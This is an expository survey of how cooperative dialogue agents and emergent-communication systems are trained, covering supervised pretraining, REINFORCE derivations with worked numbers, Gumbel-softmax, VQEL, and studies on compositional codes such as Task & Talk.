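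The table gives the accuracy of agents taught as listeners. Guessing would give 20 percent. "Shapes" are artificial objects with three properties, and "concepts" are things such as pelicans and forks. The teacher describes concepts more selectively than shapes, as a person would.

| Examples from the teacher | Shapes, listening | Shapes, speaking | Concepts, listening | Concepts, speaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
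| 5 | 33.4% | 30.6% | 32.8% | 22.7% |
| 10 | 54.6% | 41.8% | 44.5% | 28.2% |
| 50 | 97.6% | 88.3% | 60.5% | 49.5% |
| 200 | 100.0% | 99.6% | 78.7% | 81.2% |

After 50 examples with shapes, the agents can speak fairly well without having been taught to speak. But these agents also stored the teacher's messages and kept training on them with a maximum-likelihood loss. When Lovering and Pavlick removed that loss, no amount of self-play made up for the small number of examples. When they removed self-play instead, the agents did poorly in the role they hadn't been taught. Training on the stored messages thus ties the words to the teacher's meanings, and self-play transfers those meanings to the other role.

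The best agents trained without a teacher reached about 99 percent accuracy on shapes in both roles, but the meaning of their words depended on which agent was speaking. Unlike Lowe and colleagues, Lovering and Pavlick got good results without a special schedule, perhaps because they alternated lessons and self-play from the start.

### Recent evidence from language models

Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning is now common practice for large language models. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the supervised stage as essential if a model doesn't know the task or can't produce enough successful attempts on its own. This is also the argument for pretraining Q-Bot and A-Bot, but most of the experiments concern mathematics, where the reward depends on a correct answer and no partner has to understand what the model writes.

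Some researchers have tried to replace the two stages with a single one that mixes both kinds of training. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) found that several reports of success relied on faulty comparisons. Because of a software bug, the supervised training in the two-stage baseline had ignored much of its data at each update. With this and a smaller bug fixed, the two-stage method averaged 57.0 percent on six mathematics tests, against 53.2 for the best mixed method. With Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model with less mathematical knowledge, the two-stage method scored 43.7 on five tests, against 21.5 for mixed training, although the 21.5 comes from another team's paper and a different prompt format.

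The training curves for Llama show why the order matters. After supervised training, the model solved about 60 percent of the training problems at the start of reinforcement learning. The two mixed methods that Limozin and colleagues ran themselves started near zero and never got above 30 percent. The experiments don't rule out that mixing could help after a proper supervised stage, where Lowe and colleagues found it useful.

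*Beyond Two-Stage Training* (2025) compared ways of combining supervised training with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Adding the two losses with equal weight did worse than reinforcement learning alone. Starting with supervised training helped early on, but the advantage shrank as reinforcement learning continued. The paper takes these results as a reason to keep some supervision throughout, provided that one can pick out the part that increases the reward.

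*Playpen* (Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues, 2025) is the closest recent counterpart to Q-Bot and A-Bot, and it gives the least support for a separate imitation stage. The study trained Llama-3.1-8B on dialogue games such as Taboo, in which one player describes a word without using certain other words and the other guesses it. For imitation, the model trained on successful games played by various language models. For self-play, it played with itself and learned from the score. The results below combine how often the model finished a game within the rules with how well it played.

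| Training | New rounds of the training games | Other games |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 19.4 | 24.6 |
| Imitation | 40.1 | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 24.9 | 33.9 |
| Imitation, then self-play | 24.3 | 31.8 |

Imitation doubled the score on the training games, but the gain did not carry over to other games. Adding self-play afterwards removed most of that gain, and the two stages together scored slightly below self-play alone on both measures. The experiment used one small model and one set of training choices, so the small differences may not mean much. The result is still plausible, because Llama could already speak English and finish more than half of the games, so it didn't need an imitation stage to earn its first rewards, whereas Q-Bot and A-Bot had to learn their English from VisDial.

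## The REINFORCE updates for both agents

In the self-play rounds, the agents have no human question or answer to copy, so Das and colleagues train them with REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. After each round, the algorithm changes the log-probability of what the agents said in proportion to the reward.

### From reward to gradient

Let θ_Q be the parameters behind Q-Bot's questions and θ_A those behind A-Bot's answers. In a given round, Q-Bot is in state s_Q and A-Bot, having received the question, is in state s_A. The expected reward for the round is

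J = Σ_q Σ_a π_Q(q | s_Q) · π_A(a | s_A) · r(q, a)

This is the average reward over all possible exchanges, each weighted by its probability. The gradient of J with respect to θ_Q, written ∇_Q J, gives the rate at which J changes with each of Q-Bot's parameters. One can derive it in three steps:

1. Only π_Q depends on θ_Q, so ∇_Q J = Σ_q Σ_a ∇_Q π_Q(q | s_Q) · π_A(a | s_A) · r(q, a).
2. The derivative of log x is 1/x, so ∇π = π · ∇log π. Substituting this gives ∇_Q J = Σ_q Σ_a π_Q(q | s_Q) · π_A(a | s_A) · r(q, a) · ∇_Q log π_Q(q | s_Q).
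3. Each term now contains the probability of its exchange, so the sum is again an average: ∇_Q J = E[r · ∇_Q log π_Q(q | s_Q)].

The same steps for A-Bot give ∇_A J = E[r · ∇_A log π_A(a | s_A)], with the same reward r.

The second step makes the method practical because an average can be estimated from samples, without summing over every possible question. Das and colleagues draw one question from Q-Bot and one answer from A-Bot, compute the reward, and multiply it by the gradient of the log-probability of each utterance. The gradient estimate from a single round may point in a bad direction, but it is right on average.

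The derivation treats the reward as a plain number, so it doesn't matter how complicated the calculation behind it is. This is a simplification in the image-guessing game, because Q-Bot's encoders, which belong to θ_Q, also affect the guess and therefore the reward. The formula leaves out that effect.

As in supervised pretraining, the log-probability of an utterance is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, w₁ to w_n:

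log π_Q(q | s_Q) = Σᵢ log π_Q(wᵢ | s_Q, w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

The gradient is therefore also a sum over words, and the same reward multiplies every term. If A-Bot answers "two people" and the reward for the round is +2, the update raises the log-probability of "two", of "people" after "two", and of stopping there. It does this even if Q-Bot only needed the word "two". The agents can learn which words are useful only over many rounds, because useless words also appear in utterances that get low rewards.

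If r is always 1 and the words come from a human, the REINFORCE update is the same as the maximum-likelihood update used in supervised pretraining. In self-play, each agent in effect imitates its own words, and the reward determines how strongly.

### One update in numbers

Suppose Q-Bot can ask only two questions and gives each a probability of 0.5. The network computes a score for each question, z₁ and z₂, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

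π₁ = e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂)

The scores z₁ and z₂ both start at 0, so each question has probability 0.5. Q-Bot samples question 1, the reward is +2, and the learning rate, which scales each step, is 0.1. The derivative of log π₁ is 1 − π₁ = 0.5 with respect to z₁, and −π₂ = −0.5 with respect to z₂. So z₁ rises by 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and z₂ falls by 0.1. The new probability of question 1 is e^0.1 / (e^0.1 + e^−0.1) ≈ 0.55.

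| Question sampled | Reward | New probability of question 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | 0.550 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.475 |
| 2 | +2 | 0.450 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.525 |

The real Q-Bot uses the same millions of parameters for all its questions instead of keeping a separate score for each, so an update that favours "Is it sunny?" will probably also favour "Is it a sunny day?". Das and colleagues use a learning rate of 0.001 and keep each component of the gradient between −5 and 5, so that an extreme reward can't ruin the networks in one step.

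### The guess learns by regression

Q-Bot doesn't sample its guess, so the regression layer can learn directly from the squared distance to the true vector, Σₖ (ŷₖ − yₖ)². The derivative with respect to the k-th number in the guess is 2(ŷₖ − yₖ). If the guess has a 3 where the true vector has a 1, the derivative is 4, and training lowers the 3. The words are harder to train because a single number applies to all of them, while the regression layer gets 4,096 separate corrections in each round.

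In research on invented languages, the listener often learns from exact gradients and the speaker from a rule like REINFORCE. *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019) uses this combination, which converged faster and more stably in preliminary experiments than the other methods tried.

### Which exchange earned the reward?

Das and colleagues start with the goal of maximising the total reward for the dialogue. But they found that treating the whole dialogue as one unit fails to separate good exchanges from bad ones, so they multiply each round's gradient by that round's reward alone.

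There are intermediate options. A discounted return credits an action with its own reward and with later rewards, which count for less the later they come:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ · rₜ₊₁ + γ² · rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The method of Das and colleagues corresponds to γ = 0. The table uses the earlier example in which the distance goes from 10 to 7, then 8, then 5.

| Round | Reward | Credit with γ = 0 | Credit with γ = 0.5 | Credit with γ = 1 | Credit if every round gets the total |
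|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | +3 | +3.25 | +5 | +5 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | +0.5 | +2 | +5 |
| 3 | +3 | +3 | +3 | +3 | +5 |

Suppose Q-Bot asks whether there is a table, whether there is anything on it, and what kind of food it is. If only the last answer improves the guess, by 4, the first question gets no credit with γ = 0. It would get 0.9² × 4 = 3.24 with γ = 0.9. Setting γ = 0 therefore gives Q-Bot little incentive to plan ahead, and it should prefer questions whose answers improve the guess immediately.

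But later rewards also depend on later words, which adds noise. With γ = 1, the credit for the first question in a ten-round game includes nine rewards from later exchanges that may have nothing to do with it. Even a useless question would get credit for any progress made after it. That would be a problem for agents that already tend to repeat themselves. Per-round rewards give a repeated question little credit because it usually brings little new information. Das and colleagues publish no figures for different values of γ, so it's unclear how much their choice helps or hurts.

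Neither option divides the credit between the two agents within a round. If Q-Bot asks a good question and A-Bot gives a wrong answer, both get the same negative reward, and the update makes the good question less probable.

### Why there is no baseline

Many implementations of REINFORCE subtract a baseline b, an estimate of the expected reward, and multiply the gradient by r − b. Suppose question 1 always earns +2 and question 2 always earns +1. Without a baseline, every update after question 2 makes question 2 more probable, although it is the worse choice. Question 1 should eventually become the more probable one because its updates are twice as large, but progress is erratic. With the numbers from the worked update, z₁ rises by 0.1 after question 1 and falls by 0.05 after question 2, for an average gain of 0.025. With a baseline of 1.5, r − b is +0.5 for question 1 and −0.5 for question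 2, and z₁ rises by 0.025 whichever one Q-Bot samples.

A baseline doesn't change the expected gradient as long as it doesn't depend on the sampled question. It contributes b · Σ π · ∇log π = b · Σ ∇π, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. A baseline can therefore reduce noise without introducing bias. It can be a running average of past rewards or the prediction of a second network. The group-relative methods now common for large language models use the average reward over several attempts at the same prompt.

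Das and colleagues use no state-dependent baseline, because supervised pretraining provides a sensible start and the rewards are centred on zero, so many samples get positive reinforcement and many get negative. The second reason is only partly convincing. The pretrained agents' guesses improve at first and then get worse, so rewards are positive on average in early rounds and negative in late ones. Most early questions would then become more probable, whether or not they were better than the alternatives. Even a baseline with a separate constant for each round might have helped, but none of the published comparisons includes a baseline.

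An agent trained with REINFORCE learns only about the utterances it tries. If it asks one question with probability close to 1, it almost never finds out whether another would be better. A common remedy is a bonus for entropy, which is higher when an agent spreads its probability over more options. *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (2019) found that a small bonus was crucial when training a sender with REINFORCE, but a large one prevented successful communication.

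### Each agent is a moving target

A-Bot is part of Q-Bot's environment and changes with every update, which makes that environment non-stationary. Suppose A-Bot answers questions about colour badly at first, so they earn negative rewards and Q-Bot learns to avoid them. If A-Bot later gets better at colours, Q-Bot may ask about them too rarely to unlearn this habit.

In their toy world of 64 objects, Das and colleagues used a simpler method, a table of estimated future rewards for each action in each state. They froze one agent while the other learned, then swapped their roles. With photographs, they updated both agents from the same exchange.

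Because Q-Bot and A-Bot share a reward, their gradients are two parts of the gradient of a single quantity, J. If both agents take a small enough step along their exact gradients, J goes up, just as it would for the single "meta-agent" that Das and colleagues describe. A competitive game has no such guarantee, because one player's gain can be the other's loss. In practice, though, the steps are noisy and finite, and the agents can still settle on a poor code that neither can improve alone, as in Lewis's game.

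In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Dialogue Model Training Via Reinforcement Learning*, Papangelis, Wang and colleagues (2019) had more trouble with a changing partner. They trained two agents to talk about restaurants in Cambridge. The seeker has a goal, such as finding a cheap restaurant in the north of the city, and the provider has a database. Each agent chooses among 23 dialogue acts, such as asking for a phone number. Separate networks, trained beforehand, turn the acts into English and back.

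These networks also make mistakes. In one failed dialogue, the seeker asked for the phone number and the provider's policy correctly chose to give it, but the provider's language network produced a post code. The policy still shared in the penalty.

Agents trained with policy gradients did worse than agents trained only on recorded dialogues, even when Papangelis and colleagues trained the two sides in turn. They got better results with WoLF-PHC, an algorithm in which an agent learns slowly while it is winning, so that its partner can adapt, and quickly while it is losing. An agent counts as winning if its current policy has a higher expected value than the average of its past policies. Papangelis and colleagues don't report the policy-gradient agents' scores, so readers can't tell how large the gap was. WoLF-PHC keeps a separate value for every action in every state, so it suits a choice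 among 23 acts far better than a choice among sentences.

### GuessWhat?!, with only one learner

*End-to-end optimization of goal-driven and visually grounded dialogue systems* (Strub, de Vries and colleagues, 2017) avoided the moving target. In its game, GuessWhat?!, both players see the same photograph. The answerer is assigned one object in it, and the questioner has to identify that object by asking yes-or-no questions. A list of the objects appears when the questioner is ready to guess. The dataset contains 155,281 human dialogues about 66,537 photographs.

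Strub and colleagues trained three networks on the human games: a question generator, an answerer and a guesser. They then froze the answerer and the guesser and trained only the question generator with REINFORCE.

| | Image-guessing game | GuessWhat?! |
|---|---|---|
| What the questioner sees | A caption | The photograph, without the target marked |
| Possible answers | Any sequence of words | "Yes", "no" or "not applicable" |
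| What learns from reward | Questions and answers | Questions only |
| The guess | Keeps learning by regression | Comes from a frozen network |
| One action | A whole question or answer | A single word |
| Reward | Change in distance after each round | 1 for the right object at the end, otherwise 0 |
| Baseline | None | Learned |
| Length | Ten rounds | At most eight questions of up to 12 words |

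The question generator chooses each word from a vocabulary of nearly 5,000. Two of the options are special markers. One ends the question and triggers an answer, and the other ends the dialogue and triggers the guess. If S is the set of words the generator chose in a game, the gradient is the average over many games of

Σ_{t in S} ∇log π(wₜ | xₜ) · (Gₜ − b(xₜ))

where xₜ consists of the photograph, the dialogue so far and the unfinished question, and Gₜ is the discounted return from that word on.

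Without discounting or a baseline, treating each word as an action gives the same gradient as treating each whole question as an action, because every word in a game gets the same credit. Using words as actions lets the baseline change from word to word. Strub and colleagues use a small network that takes the generator's internal state as input and predicts the reward, and they train it to minimise its squared error.

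A baseline matters more here than in the image-guessing game because the reward is never negative. Without one, a win would make every word in the game more probable, and a loss would change nothing directly. If the baseline predicts 0.8 for an easy photograph, a win counts as only +0.2 and a loss as −0.8. If it predicts 0.2 for a crowded photograph, a win counts as +0.8. Credit assignment is still crude because a single win or loss is the only signal for up to 96 words.

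The first version of *End-to-end optimization of goal-driven and visually grounded dialogue systems* (2017) gives the supervised question generator 45.0 percent on new photographs, and 62.0 percent after REINFORCE, when both sample their words. The supervised generator reaches 53.0 percent with beam search, which keeps several promising word sequences while looking for the most probable one. These figures are percentages of human performance, which is itself 84.4 percent, as the table's caption indicates, although the text calls them accuracies. The conference version confirms this by giving raw accuracies, since 38.0 divided by 84.4 is 45.0 percent.

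| Questions on new photographs | Raw accuracy | Share of human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 18.1% | 21.4% |
| Supervised, sampled | 38.0% | 45.0% |
| Supervised, beam search | 44.8% | 53.0% |
| REINFORCE, most probable word each time | 48.5% | 57.5% |
| REINFORCE, sampled | 52.3% | 62.0% |
| Human questions and answers, frozen guesser | 63.8% | 75.6% |
| Human players | 84.4% | 100% |

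The true gain with sampling is therefore 14.3 percentage points, and the gain over supervised beam search is 7.5 points. Even with human dialogues, the frozen guesser finds the target in only 63.8 percent of games, so REINFORCE closed more than half of the gap between the sampled supervised questions and human dialogue.

Shekhar, Venkatesh and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond task success*, call the published result for REINFORCE obsolete. They point to the project's code page, which lists 56.5 percent with sampling and 58.4 percent when the generator always picks the most probable word. When they ran the code, they got about 56 percent with sampling but could not reproduce the 58.4 percent.

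After REINFORCE, the generator stops after 4.1 questions on average, although the reward contains no penalty for asking more. Strub and colleagues suggest that stopping early raises the reward because extra, noisy questions confuse the guesser. Sometimes the generator stops too early, especially if the photograph contains many objects of the same kind. Supervised beam search stops too late because it ranks continuations by their average log-probability per word. Almost every question starts with the highly predictable "is it", so another question nearly always scores higher than stopping.

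When both generators sample their questions, REINFORCE reduces the number of different words from 2,893 to 1,194. The conference version compares about 1,200 words after REINFORCE with about 500 for supervised beam search, and concludes that REINFORCE benefits from exploring the vocabulary. That comparison is misleading because beam search itself sharply reduces the variety of words.

The frozen partners help explain which questions the questioner still asks after REINFORCE. The answerer is wrong on 21.5 percent of human questions. It is given the target's category and position but not the image, so it can't check a colour. Shekhar and colleagues found that 0.12 percent of the questions after REINFORCE were about colour, compared with 15.5 percent for people, and 74.8 percent were about location, compared with 40 percent for people. Favouring location over colour is sensible with this answerer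 but would be strange with a human partner, who can see the object's colour.

Shekhar and colleagues also found that 96.5 percent of the games contained a repeated question. In one, the generator produced "is it in top?" four times in a row and the guesser still picked the wrong object. The repetition may have been worse because their games had eight questions, about twice as many as the generator produced before stopping in the original study.

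Their own questioner learns from self-play without a policy gradient. It plays new games with a frozen answerer. Supervised training on the known target updates the guesser and the encoder that the guesser shares with the question generator. At regular intervals, the question generator trains again on human questions, not on a reward, to adjust to the changed encoder.

With eight questions, this questioner reached 58.4 percent accuracy, against 56.3 percent for REINFORCE. With five questions, it reached 53.7 percent, against 56.2 percent for REINFORCE. It repeated a question in 52 percent of games, and its mix of question types was much closer to people's. These results show that a questioner can reach a similar score without most of the damage to the questions. They don't show that REINFORCE is a weak way to learn from self-play, because the new questioner has a better architecture and scored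 49.7 percent before any self-play, against 40.7 percent for the older supervised model.

### Gumbel-softmax

REINFORCE passes on only the reward, so when Q-Bot's guess gets worse, A-Bot's update doesn't account for how each word of its answer contributed. An exact calculation through Q-Bot's network could show this, but the training signal can't pass back through discrete words.

Gumbel-softmax gets around this with a smooth imitation of sampling. To sample a word, one can draw a random number uₖ between 0 and 1 for each word k, convert it to gₖ = −log(−log uₖ), and pick the word with the largest log pₖ + gₖ. This selects each word with exactly its probability pₖ. Gumbel-softmax replaces the choice of the largest value with a softmax:

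w̃ₖ = exp((log pₖ + gₖ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

The temperature τ controls how close the message is to a single word. Suppose "red" has a probability of 0.6 and "blue" 0.4, and their random terms are 0.1 and 0.9. Adding each random term to the log of the probability gives "red" a score of −0.41 and "blue" a higher score of −0.02. At τ = 1 the message is 40 percent "red" and 60 percent "blue", and at τ = 0.1 it is 98 percent "blue". Because this blend changes smoothly with the probabilities, the receiver's error can pass back through it to the sender.

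However, a blend can carry far more information than a word, which brings back the problem that discrete messages were meant to solve. Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, found that success fell by up to 20 percent when agents trained on blends had to use real symbols. They therefore prefer a "straight-through" version, in which the receiver gets the single winning word but the sender is updated with the gradient of the blend. This gradient is biased because the sender never sent the blend. But after 400 updates, it was less than 90 degrees from the true gradient more than 99 percent of the time, so small steps along it should still help.

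Havrylov and Titov compared this method with REINFORCE in a game where a sender describes a photograph and a receiver picks it out from a set of 128. The agents had 10,000 symbols with no prior meaning and sent messages of up to 14 symbols. REINFORCE usually needed five times as many updates, and the codes it produced were less successful. It did better only when messages were limited to a single symbol. Havrylov and Titov suggest that in this easier case, having an unbiased gradient matters more than having a less noisy one.

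*EGG* (2019), a software toolkit for such experiments, offers both REINFORCE and Gumbel-softmax. The choice depends partly on who the partner is. REINFORCE can learn from a person or from a program that returns only a score, but Gumbel-softmax can't, because it needs a differentiable path through the receiver's network. Neither method changes what the reward measures, so faster learning doesn't by itself make the words more useful to people.

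### Learning a code alone first

*Emergent Quantized Communication* (2022) states that Gumbel-softmax also limits capacity by encoding only one symbol per vector, and that its random sampling makes training less accurate and require more computation. The paper instead uses quantisation, which rounds continuous values to a limited set.

*VQEL* (Samiei, Jamalkhah and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) combines quantisation with a different kind of self-play, in which a single agent talks to itself. The agent keeps a codebook with one vector for each symbol. To describe an object, the agent produces a vector at each step and replaces it with the most similar one in the codebook. It then reads its own message and tries to pick the object out of a set. Because the same agent writes and reads the message, the error can be backpropagated through it, with the straight-through trick passing the gradient through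 the replacement step.

After this stage, the agent sends plain symbols to a separate receiver. No gradient can pass between the two agents, so the sender is trained with REINFORCE again, but it now starts with a working code. The experiments use four-symbol messages drawn from a set of ten symbols. The table gives the accuracy of picking the right item out of 100, where guessing would give 1 percent.

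| Method | Artificial objects | Coloured shapes | Shapes in varying positions | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-softmax, straight-through | 78% | 82% | 81% | 90% |
| REINFORCE | 51% | 86% | 88% | 93% |
| VQEL, sender practises alone first | 86% | 91% | 93% | 91% |
| VQEL, both agents practise alone first | 90% | 91% | 92% | 94% |
| VQEL without practice alone | 28% | 88% | 88% | 87% |

The advantage is largest for the artificial objects, which are lists of four attributes with ten values each. Nothing in the input makes one value more similar to another, so the agents must find an arbitrary code for 10,000 objects with exactly 10,000 possible messages. REINFORCE is unreliable on these objects, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points between runs. With images, the gains over the better of the two older methods are one to five points, and with faces REINFORCE beats the version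 in which only the sender practises.

The last row shows that the codebook alone isn't responsible for the gains. Solo practice isn't enough either, since a Gumbel-softmax sender did no better with it than without it when Samiei and colleagues tried this. Giving only the receiver solo practice didn't help, because the receiver's codebook goes unused once the sender chooses the symbols. These agents never see human language, and their ten symbols get arbitrary meanings from the sender's codebook.

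## What language agents invent when they start from nothing

Before they tried photographs, Das and colleagues tested whether two agents could invent a question-and-answer language without any human examples. They used the toy world of 64 objects described earlier, with four shapes, four colours and four styles. A-Bot receives the object's shape, colour and style directly, so it can't misperceive them. Q-Bot receives one of six tasks, each an ordered pair of attributes to find out, and A-Bot doesn't know which task it is. If the object is a purple filled square and the task is (shape, colour), the correct guess is (square, purple).

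The symbols have no meaning at the start. In each of two rounds, Q-Bot sends X, Y or Z and A-Bot replies with 1, 2, 3 or 4. After the second round, Q-Bot guesses one of 144 possible pairs of values, and both agents get +1 if the guess is right and −1 if it is wrong. They learn by tabular Q-learning, using the tables of estimated future rewards described earlier. During training, an agent takes the action with the highest estimate 60 percent of the time and otherwise tries another.

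The pair quickly learned an optimal strategy with a code that is easy to read. X asks for the colour, Y for the shape and Z for the style. After X, the answer 1 means purple, 2 green, 3 blue and 4 red, and the answers to Y and Z work the same way. The language is compositional, because the meaning of a message comes from parts that keep their meaning in other messages. For example, 1 after X means purple whether the object is a square or a star. Someone who had memorised the 3 question meanings and 12 answer meanings could take over either role.

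### Task & Talk

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, tested how much this result depended on the restrictions on the agents. All four authors had worked on the earlier study. In their version of the game, which they call Task & Talk, they replaced the tables with recurrent networks trained by REINFORCE. A table has no estimates for objects absent from training, but a network may generalize to them, so they trained the agents on 80 percent of the objects and tested them on the rest.

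Kottur and colleagues gave the agents a reward of +1 for a right guess and −10 for a wrong one because training converged faster with these values. Every symbol in a dialogue received the same credit. In all three settings, the agents reached near-perfect accuracy on the training objects but did much worse on unseen ones.

| | 64 question and 64 answer symbols | 3 question and 12 answer symbols | 3 question and 4 answer symbols, A-Bot without memory |
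|---|---|---|---|
| Possible pairs of answers | 64² = 4,096 | 12² = 144 | 4² = 16 |
| Unseen objects, both attributes right | 25.6% | 38.5% | 74.4% |
| Unseen objects, at least one right | 79.5% | 88.4% | 94.9% |
| Compositional code | No | No | Yes |

Random guessing among the four values of each attribute would get both attributes right 6.25 percent of the time. The test is small, though. The percentages in the first row of results match 20, 30 and 58 correct answers out of 78, which suggests 13 unseen objects with six tasks each.

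With 64 answer symbols, A-Bot had 4,096 possible pairs of answers for 64 objects. It mostly ignored the questions and used each pair as a code for a whole object. For a red filled triangle, for example, A-Bot answered 14 and then 31 in one dialogue, and 40 and then 1 in another. None of these symbols means "red" or "triangle" by itself. Q-Bot identified the object from the pair and then reported the two attributes its task required, so its questions were unnecessary.

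The agents got at least one attribute right in 79.5 percent of cases with unseen objects, even though a codebook has no entry for such objects. A-Bot may have used the code of a similar object, for example describing an unseen red filled triangle with the code for a red dotted triangle. Q-Bot would then get both attributes right in the third of tasks that don't ask about style, and one right in the rest. That would give 33 percent for both attributes and 100 percent for at least one. The measured rates were somewhat lower, at 25.6 and 79.5 percent, as would be expected if A-Bot sometimes chose a less similar object.

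The second setting has one question symbol for each attribute and one answer symbol for each of the 12 values. This seemingly natural vocabulary doesn't rule out a codebook, because its 144 pairs of answers are still more than enough to number 64 objects. The agents found a different unreadable code. Q-Bot conveyed its whole task in the first question, using X for shape and style, Y for colour and shape, and Z for colour and style, in either order. Its second question had no consistent meaning. A-Bot then had to distinguish only 16 combinations of values for the two attributes, which it did by using its two answers together.

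Suppose Q-Bot opens with Y, and A-Bot first answers 1. That answer might mean "a blue square, a red triangle, a green circle or a purple star". A second answer of 2 might then select the red triangle, while the same 2 after a first answer of 3 might select a green square. Kottur and colleagues call this strategy set partitioning. The meaning of 2 depends on the round and on the answer before it, so a person who had worked it out in one dialogue would misread it in the next.

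Kottur and colleagues attribute the 38.5 percent to the lack of compositionality, but that can't be the whole explanation. Even if the agents had never seen a red filled triangle, they had almost certainly seen red triangles in other styles, so a code for pairs of attributes could have worked for nearly every unseen object. A-Bot also had 144 pairs of answers for 16 combinations, so its answers may have varied with the attribute that Q-Bot hadn't asked about.

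In the third setting, A-Bot had only four symbols and lost its memory after every round, so it couldn't tell the first round from the second. The agents now developed a readable code. In one dialogue about a red filled square, Q-Bot's task was (shape, colour). It sent Y and A-Bot replied 2, meaning "square". It then sent X and A-Bot replied 4, meaning "red". When the task was (colour, shape), Q-Bot asked the same questions in the same order and rearranged the answers afterwards.

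Kottur and colleagues describe coaxing the agents towards such a language, but these rules leave no other way to win every game. A-Bot without memory always gives the same answer to the same question about the same object. Asking X twice therefore allows only four different messages, so Q-Bot has to use two different symbols. There are three ways to choose two of the three symbols, and Q-Bot needs a different one for each of the three pairs of attributes. Suppose it uses X and Y to learn colour and shape, and X and Z to learn colour and style. The 16 possible pairs of answers to X and Y are just enough for the 16 combinations of colour and shape, so the answer to X can't also depend on style. For the same reason, the answers to X and Z leave no room for X to depend on shape. The answer to X can therefore only mean a colour, and by the same reasoning Y gives shape and Z gives style. The only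 codes that always win are the 82,944 readable ones counted earlier.

In most of the remaining errors on unseen objects, the questions were right but A-Bot answered them incorrectly. It had learned what each question meant but did not always apply this to a new combination of attributes.

The readable code in the first study also depended on restrictions. A-Bot had four symbols there too, but it kept its memory. Das and colleagues instead hid the task from Q-Bot when it made its final guess, so it had to guess from the dialogue alone. Q-Bot therefore could not use the same questions for (colour, shape) and (shape, colour), because the dialogue would not show which order to report. Kottur and colleagues find it somewhat unnatural for Q-Bot to remember its task while asking questions and forget it before guessing.

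That restriction still permits unreadable codes that earn the full reward. For example, Q-Bot could use its first symbol for the two attributes and its second for their order, and A-Bot could use its two answers together to number the 16 combinations. The experiment shows that agents can arrive at a readable code under tight limits, but the limits alone don't explain why they settled on it.

Kottur and colleagues also traced when the symbols in their third setting acquired their meanings. By about epoch 20, Q-Bot had settled on its first question for five of the six tasks. Most meanings became fixed within 25 epochs, as accuracy rose from 40 to 80 percent. Q-Bot didn't settle on its first question for the last task, (style, colour), until about epoch 170, and the agents then converged at once.

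### Repeating the experiment with a harder test

Cogswell, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission*, found two weaknesses in this evaluation. Kottur and colleagues did not report how much results varied between training runs, and the variation was large. Their test also rewarded codes that were only partly compositional. An agent with one word for red triangles and another for red filled objects could combine them to describe an unseen red filled triangle, without having a word for "red".

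In their harder test, Cogswell and colleagues withheld every object with certain pairs of attributes, such as all green dotted objects. They ran each setting 16 times, using four random starting points and four test sets. The smallest vocabulary combined with a memoryless A-Bot again gave the best results. But removing only the memory made no difference when they trained a single pair of bots. Kottur and colleagues had reduced the vocabulary and removed the memory in the same step, so they couldn't tell the two effects apart. A memoryless A-Bot needs a readable code to win every time, but that doesn't determine how well its network will apply the code to new objects.

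Cogswell and colleagues then tested turnover by training five Q-Bots and five A-Bots in random pairings and regularly replacing one of each with an untrained network. A newcomer earns rewards sooner if it picks up the existing language, so a code that is easy to learn should survive better. In the best configuration, accuracy on the harder test rose from 13 to 46 percent. Results were similar whether they replaced the oldest agents, the worst ones or random ones.

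The newcomers seem to have learned from the others. In one comparison, a recently added A-Bot used nearly the same language as an older one, and Q-Bot made the same mistakes with both about green circles, purple circles and red triangles. Populations without turnover usually did better than single pairs, but worse than populations with it. Even at 46 percent, the agents still failed on more than half of the unseen combinations.

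### Does generalisation require compositionality?

Some researchers treat success on unseen combinations as evidence of compositionality. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, measured the two separately. In their game, a sender describes an object in a single message, and a receiver must reconstruct all its attributes. The smallest worlds had at most a few dozen objects, and the largest had two attributes with 100 values each, for 10,000 objects. The team held out 10 percent of the combinations for testing.

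Accuracy on new combinations rose with the number of objects (rank correlation 0.86) and was nearly perfect in the largest worlds. The effect remained when Chaabouni and colleagues kept the number of training examples constant, so it came from the variety of objects. An agent that sees red on a hundred shapes has more reason to treat colour as a separate attribute than one that sees it on four. The researchers warn that failures in small worlds, including the one in Task & Talk, may be weak evidence of what neural networks can do.

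To measure compositionality, they use a score called positional disentanglement, or posdis. It is the average over all positions j in the message of

[I(sⱼ; a₁) − I(sⱼ; a₂)] / H(sⱼ)

Here I(sⱼ; a) is the mutual information between the symbol in position j and an attribute a, or how much the symbol reveals about that attribute. The symbol reveals most about a₁ and second most about a₂. H(sⱼ) is the symbol's entropy, which scales the result to between 0 and 1. A code that always gives the colour first and the shape second scores 1. In the set-partitioning example, the first answer leaves all four colours and all four shapes possible. If they are equally likely, that answer reveals nothing about either attribute alone and contributes 0.

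Chaabouni and colleagues found almost no relation between compositionality and generalisation. Of the 141 combinations of world size, vocabulary and message length they tested, only four showed a significant correlation between any of their measures of compositionality and accuracy on new objects. In the setting they examined most closely, codes with over 98 percent accuracy had scores from 0.02 to 0.72 on posdis, one of those measures. Agents can therefore generalise without a high posdis score, but a high score makes generalisation likely, since 90 percent of the codes that scored above 0.5 reached an accuracy above 80 percent.

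For example, one of their codes uses three symbols to describe two attributes with 100 values each, although two symbols would be enough. The third symbol alone identifies the first attribute 89 percent of the time, and the second symbol alone identifies the second attribute 68 percent of the time. The first symbol resolves the ambiguities in both. Chaabouni and colleagues point out that human languages also contain ambiguous words, which people usually resolve from the rest of the phrase.

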